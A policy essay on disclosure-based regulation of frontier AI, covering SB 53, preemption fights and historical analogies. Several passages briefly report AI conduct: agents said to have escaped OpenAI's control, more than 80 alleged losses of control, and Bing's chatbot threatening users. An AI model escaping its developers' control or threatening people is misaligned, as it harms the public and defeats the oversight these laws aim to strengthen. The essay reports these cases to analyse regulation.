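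Drinking water offers better evidence that disclosure can work. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to send their customers yearly reports on contaminants and violations. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It compared changes in violations at larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, with changes at smaller ones, which could publicise it in cheaper ways. It estimated that requiring suppliers to mail reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

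Few households can choose another water supplier, so competition for customers is unlikely to explain this. Managers probably disliked admitting violations to everyone in town, including the local officials they answered to. They also had a legal limit to measure themselves against, because the reports told customers about breaches of existing health standards, which regulators could enforce.

The Toxics Release Inventory requires American factories to report their releases of listed chemicals every year, but they may release as much as other laws allow. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade.

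Investors seem to have been an important audience. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the first set of reports lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

It is less clear how much of the overall fall was real. Other environmental laws became stricter in the same years, and factories often estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions factories had reported. Factories also only have to report chemicals they use above a threshold amount. Bennear (2008), in *What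 Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, because a factory that falls below the threshold disappears from the data even though it may still be polluting.

Frontier AI laws have a similar weakness. A developer that trains a dangerous model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations does not have to disclose it, and better algorithms will make it easier to build dangerous models below that threshold.

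### Who has to read the disclosures?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails. They say legislators like it because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition. But it works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. Most people don't want to become experts on every loan, medical treatment or set of online terms, and each new disclosure competes with the others for their attention.

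Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), though Shen and colleagues note that many of the 18 policies the book examines were ineffective or even counterproductive. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in a decision they already face, and when companies notice the response and have a reason to react. A grade on a restaurant door, for example, is unusually easy to use when choosing where to eat. They also think disclosure rules must keep improving, because companies find loopholes.

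These views conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is most convincing when a rule depends on busy consumers to read the disclosures. A safety framework doesn't have to, because a few hundred researchers, journalists, officials and engineers at rival companies can read it on everyone's behalf, much as investors and campaigners did with the toxics data. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about why legislators find disclosure so attractive, and California fits their description well.

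A more serious problem is that an AI developer's customers have little reason to act on what these readers find. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade lowers their own risk of food poisoning. But a company choosing between two models cares about price and performance, and it would bear only a tiny share of the harm if one of them helped somebody start a pandemic, so it might sensibly buy the more dangerous model even if it were perfectly informed. Frontier AI disclosures therefore depend on regulators, courts, investors, employees and rivals to put the pressure on developers that customers put on restaurants.

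### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The conditions are much closer to being met for released models than for models that developers use only internally. The entries below are judgements about California's law.

| Condition | Frameworks and reports on released models | Failures of models inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company produces the information | Mostly, because the law requires it | Only after serious harm or certain kinds of deception; otherwise voluntary |
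| It is accurate | Outsiders can check some of it | Outsiders need logs and staff interviews |
| It reaches someone able to act | Researchers, journalists and rivals can read it; officials need expertise | A state office receives confidential summaries; others depend on the company |
| The company changes its conduct | Uncertain, with modest fines and no required level of safety | Publicity changed OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing; the lawsuit is undecided |

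The lack of a safety standard probably matters most for the published documents. Massachusetts water suppliers had to compare their results with limits set by public authorities, while a developer under SB 53 compares its conduct with a framework it wrote itself. The EU's disclosures should be more useful, because EU law also requires developers to reduce risk and the AI Office can act on what they disclose.

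For failures inside companies, the first condition is the weakest, and legislators could improve it without much expense. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report whatever would most change officials' understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures, even if no one had been hurt. In most cases a developer could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and a fuller account later. Officials would need the power to ask follow-up questions.

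They also warn that a duty to report the results of risk assessments can backfire if the law doesn't require thorough assessments, because developers can avoid finding bad results by not looking for them. Some state laws also limit what officials can share about internal models, so a report about a national security threat could stay with an agency that has neither the expertise nor the authority to deal with it.

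OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If a developer had to report that many, and each report took 20 hours to write, the total would be about 1,600 hours, less than a year of one person's work. California would also need a few people who could tell which incidents were dangerous.

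## Do modest rules lead to stronger ones or take their place?

A rule that does little to make models safer may still be worth passing if it helps a government write a better one later. Supporters of California's and New York's laws often defend them this way. Critics fear that a modest law will convince people the government has dealt with the problem. Experiments and older laws provide some support for both views, but there is very little evidence from AI itself.

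### The case for learning first

Nobody knows what the most powerful models will be able to do in three years, so a strict rule written today could easily target the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give SB 1047 as an example. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill. (The same is true of the thresholds in SB 53, so modest laws can go out of date too.)

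The group of experts that advised Governor Newsom after the veto recommended "trust but verify", an approach in which companies manage the risks and officials check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They expect California to need better reporting of serious incidents and a way to deal with AI systems that take over AI research. They also warn that how officials put the law into practice will shape how California manages AI risks for years, which is a good reason to begin early but also means that early mistakes could last.

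Winter and Bullock make a more ambitious version of the argument. They assume that within ten years AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that its form is very uncertain, that its military uses will eventually force governments to oversee it, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid restricting developers for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. The preparations include reporting rules, whistleblower protections, public testing, security standards, and hiring more experts than today's laws require, with audits to follow. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth the money, because so much depends on the transition going well.

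That argument would also justify strict rules, unless strict rules do serious harm. Winter and Bullock think they do. They argue that restrictions in democracies might not lower the long-run risk if authoritarian states kept developing advanced AI, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Someone who thinks the next few generations of models could be catastrophic will weigh these points differently, and more evidence about today's models may not settle the disagreement.

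Winter and Bullock want rules that cost companies little and governments a lot, but governments have adopted only the inexpensive half of this programme. SB 53 costs both very little. Winter and Bullock call it "incredibly important" to build up regulators early, yet the US testing center still gets $10 million a year. Their argument therefore supports the disclosure laws but implies that the budgets that go with them are too small.

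In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to people who want more evidence before any regulation. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules produce evidence. A badly placed threshold in a process rule makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork, while one in a ban might keep a useful product off the market.

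They also think the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what they can measure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A record without disasters can also mislead people, as the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

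Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports, and a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with its rivals'. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a public institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had given courts the power to compare documents, though SB 1047 would have done so in California.

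### What would count as enough evidence?

All of these arguments depend on governments acting on what they learn. Five years of incident reports will have no effect on policy if officials would not restrict anything regardless of what the reports contained. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But they don't say what a regulator would have to observe to know that this had happened, and people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about that too.

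Casper and colleagues warn that calls for more evidence can become a way to delay. A company that benefits from waiting can always ask for another study. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", although the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

A legislature could reduce this problem by deciding in advance. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require outside testing before release for any developer that has lost control of a model twice in a year. Lawmakers would then argue about the trigger before anyone knew which company would meet it. SB 53 has no such trigger, only yearly recommendations that legislators can ignore.

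The AI agents' escapes in 2026 were an early test of whether governments respond to what they learn. California's experts responded quickly, recommending much stronger rules within four months. But SB 53 contributed little to this, because it had produced little of the evidence.

Casper and colleagues also address the opposite worry, that reporting rules are a slippery slope towards overregulation. They argue that stronger rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This is a good answer, but it also implies that governments should stop at modest rules if the reports are reassuring, which safety advocates may not like.

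### How a modest law could help or hinder

A modest law can help a stronger one in several ways. Staff who receive and understand incident reports can tell legislators what the law fails to cover. Legislators can reuse a legal definition, as New York and Illinois did with much of California's. Companies that already keep records of their tests will find an audit easier to pass. A law can also create supporters, because firms that earn fees from audits will want audits to continue.

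A modest law can also make a stronger one less likely. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI and move on to other issues. Campaigners who work on a disclosure bill have less time to work on a licensing bill. Lawmakers in other states may copy the weak standard because it is familiar, and a company can point to its published framework to argue against stricter rules.

Some people who want an international ban on superintelligence still think modest rules are good, though strong ones would be much better. They doubt that disclosure alone can do much to stop a dangerous model, but they think published test results and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that the public will hear of alarming behavior in time to demand a ban. They add that a campaign group gives up very little by endorsing a bill like SB 53, since no stronger bill is competing with it.

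Modest rules sometimes take the place of stronger ones. The July 2025 text of SB 53 included audits, but the final version did not, and New York's current law replaced a stricter one that the legislature had already passed. When sponsors are deciding what to give up, an early promise to support any version makes it easier for them to drop the costly requirements. A group could avoid this by supporting the bill while saying which amendments would make the group withdraw its support.

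A related objection at the time was that scheduling the audits in that July text for 2030 might stop legislators from requiring them in 2027. Lawmakers might think the matter settled, even though models could become far more dangerous in the meantime. The obvious reply was that other states and Congress could still act sooner.

California legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53, so it was never tested. Illinois then passed a law requiring audits from 2028. Some people may take this as proof that SB 53 led to a stronger rule, but it is at least as easy to argue that removing California's audits helped. Illinois copied most of SB 53, and might also have copied a 2030 start date for audits if it had contained one.

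### Experiments on small requests and small policies

Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had earlier asked to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Researchers call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

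Later results were much weaker. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, combined the existing studies and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Even a large effect would be only loosely relevant to legislation. One explanation for it is that people who agree to a small request begin to see themselves as helpful. That is hard to apply to a legislature, which has hundreds of members, some of whom voted against the first law, and which faces organised opponents when the second one arrives.

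Experiments on climate policy come closer to answering the question. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in a green energy plan unless they opted out, which would cost households little but achieve much less than the tax. People could choose both, yet offering the nudge reduced support for the tax across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking.

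The researchers suggested that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much pain. When they told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax and remained popular itself. So a sponsor may hurt later bills more by presenting a disclosure law as protection from catastrophe than by presenting it as a way to gather information.

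These experiments measured opinions about policies on offer at the same time, so they can't show what happens years after a modest law takes effect, when an office exists and reports have started to arrive. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI, although it would be easy. Researchers could tell half the participants that companies must already publish safety frameworks, then ask everyone whether they support compulsory testing of frontier models.

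Some invented numbers can illustrate how much the answer matters. Suppose a strong law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 40% and a modest one would cut it by 2%. Without a modest law, the strong one has a 30% chance of passing, so the expected reduction in risk is 12%.

| Effect of the modest law on the chance of a strong one | Chance of the strong law | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
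| No modest law | 30% | 12.0% |
| Raises it | 40% | 17.2% |
| Leaves it unchanged | 30% | 13.4% |
| Lowers it slightly | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Lowers it more | 20% | 9.6% |

The modest law's direct benefit is only 1.4 percentage points, so a fall of less than four points in the chance of a strong law is enough to cancel it. Someone who thinks disclosure works better than assumed here, or that strong rules work less well, will accept a larger fall. If the modest law cut risk by 10%, it would be worth having unless it lowered the chance of the strong one from 30% to below about 7%.

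### Medicines and cigarettes

American drug law began with labelling rules. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and falsely labelled medicines and required labels to state how much alcohol, opium, cocaine and certain other drugs a product contained. A company could still sell a dangerous medicine if the label was accurate. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels didn't cover false claims to cure a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud customers, which was difficult.

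The Act did give federal chemists and inspectors a reason to examine medicines, and their bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By 1933 the FDA wanted a new law. Its staff exhibited harmful products that they had no power to remove from sale, and reporters called the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors". A bill to replace the 1906 Act reached Congress that year but made little progress for several years.

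In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it didn't. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

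The 1906 labelling law helped, because it had created an agency whose staff knew the gaps in the law, had drafted a replacement and could track down the poison. But moving from requiring labels to requiring proof of safety took 32 years and a mass poisoning, and we can't know whether Congress would have acted sooner without the 1906 law. If a modest AI law took even a third as long to lead to a stronger one, the stronger one would probably come too late to matter much.

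Cigarette labels are a less encouraging case. After the Surgeon General's report of January 1964, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule that would have required health warnings on packets and in advertisements, and several states were considering rules of their own. Congress then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required every packet to carry a mild warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The act also barred the FTC and the states from requiring any other health warning on packets or any health warning in advertisements.

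The part about advertisements expired in July 1969. As the deadline approached, the FTC planned to require warnings in advertisements again, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette advertising on radio and television, so Congress had to return to the subject. Its new law, signed in 1970, strengthened the warning and banned broadcast advertising, but permanently barred states from regulating cigarette advertising for health reasons. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on that provision to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools. Congress gave some of the power back to the states in 2009.

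The federal law blocked stronger rules on the subjects it covered, but states could still tax cigarettes and ban smoking indoors. The tobacco companies got this protection in exchange for accepting a small label. The FDA's predecessors had never had to make a comparable concession.

Two cases can't prove much, and they differ in other ways. The elixir's victims died within days or weeks of taking it, while smokers fell ill decades later. The tobacco industry was also richer and better organised than the makers of patent medicines. Still, the histories suggest that an advocate deciding whether to accept a modest law has reason to check whether it sets up an agency that can ask for more, and whether it stops anyone else from going further.

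### From a Senate vote to an executive order

Preemption is when a higher government's law overrides those of lower governments. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than the federal law does, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state laws. A modest federal law can therefore coexist with strict state rules if it sets a floor, but it replaces them if it sets a ceiling.

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Their original 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A later version shortened the ban to five years and applied it only to states that took certain federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill.

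Winter and Bullock say that Congress had never before overridden nearly all state laws on a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it. They accept that frontier AI should mainly be a federal responsibility, but want Congress to write each federal rule first and then override only the state rules it replaces. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, they note, so a broad override would be hard to repeal and Congress might take years to pass the missing federal rules.

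President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws in court. It also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). States with such laws lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

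An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this point within days of the order, and EPIC later told the FTC that the agency couldn't either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a policy statement the FTC proposed in July, under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Justice Department had also sued over that Act, but Colorado replaced it before the case could set a precedent.

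Political pressure can stop a bill even when those applying it have no legal power to block it. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, and considered it unfixable. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California's law does. It would also have required some of them to publish child protection plans. The bill had passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

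Even modest rules can meet opposition. The White House opposed Utah's bill in its letter, even though the bill would have cost developers that already complied with SB 53 very little.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption to challenge state laws in court.

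Over the next seven weeks, the sponsors narrowed the override, according to Capitol Releases, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge then supported the bill. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

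A court might read the word "new" as protecting duties that states had already enacted, or as covering any duty that general law doesn't impose. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which supports the second reading. But a sponsor's summary might not persuade judges, who would interpret the text of the Act.

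On the second reading, Illinois's audits would probably never begin. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion could probably continue, because it relies on general laws. Whistleblower protections don't fall within any of the three areas, so they would seem to survive too.

As written, section 9(b) stops states from passing the kinds of rules they have found easiest to pass, but it doesn't clearly stop them from banning the release of dangerous models, a kind of rule they have always dropped. Developers would certainly argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and they might win.

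The U.S. House of Representatives text would set a fairly high ceiling by today's standards. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so it would have covered the agents that escaped from OpenAI. A Californian who cared only about the next year might reasonably prefer it to SB 53. The danger is that a state will later learn something Congress didn't know and be unable to act on it.

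Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would displace state laws at once, while the federal market for licensed evaluators would take years to set up. The sponsors had also replaced the three-year freeze in the June draft with a narrower but permanent override. Congress could fix the timing problem by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. An expiry date would force Congress to revisit the subject, as one did with cigarettes in 1969.

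### The case for one set of rules

Companies that operate in every state have a real complaint about conflicting laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives an example in which some laws require a website to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data it would need to do so. He also expects states to define AI products differently, which would be hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

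The complaint about differing state laws is weaker for frontier safety. Winter and Bullock call the burden of a patchwork of frontier laws "almost purely hypothetical". The main duties apply to only a few rich companies, and New York and Illinois deliberately followed California's wording, so a developer can publish one framework and use it in all three states.

CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers every kind of state AI law. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 in 2025, and hardly any of them concerned catastrophic risk, so the figure is almost no help in deciding whether Congress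 should override SB 53.

A federal limit on state rules may be worth more to a developer than relief from paperwork, for the same reason that a company can be led to endorse a mild bill. If a developer expects a 5% chance each year of a state rule that would cost it $200 million, it could accept several audits in exchange for protection and still expect to save money. This is probably why federal bills that impose costly duties on developers have also tended to limit what states can require.

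Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 also had a clause overriding state laws, and the company has promised to rewrite that clause. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium, so it evidently sees a difference between replacing state laws with federal duties and replacing them with nothing. The difference is real, but smaller if the federal duties are weak.

### Trahan's floor

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption". This would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal Act does and override weaker ones. Lau and colleagues report that the full text had not appeared by the end of the month and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

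| Measure | Effect on state frontier safety laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for five or ten years, with no federal rules instead | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and lost broadband money; no direct override | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on rules for AI development | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took over part of it |
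| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent ceiling in three areas | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Override clause | Private draft; company promised to rewrite the clause |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Floor | Summary only |

A modest federal law is much safer for people who want a strong one if it sets only a floor, because states can keep experimenting with stricter rules. In California, for example, the experts recommend independent testing during training. The July bill would probably have blocked such a requirement, but a floor would allow it. With a floor, companies would lose much of what they wanted from a federal law, since they could still face 50 different sets of stricter rules.

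It may also be hard to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours but only if someone is injured, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers every loss of control. If a court compares the two laws as a whole, the state deadline might no longer apply. If it compares them one provision at a time, both could apply, and a developer whose model injured someone would have to meet the shorter deadline. Congress could prevent years of lawsuits by specifying which comparison courts should use.

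Butler suggests avoiding most of this by having federal law match the strongest state protections and letting courts resolve direct conflicts. At a panel on 1 December, neither he nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, and legislators there are considering whether to require audits.
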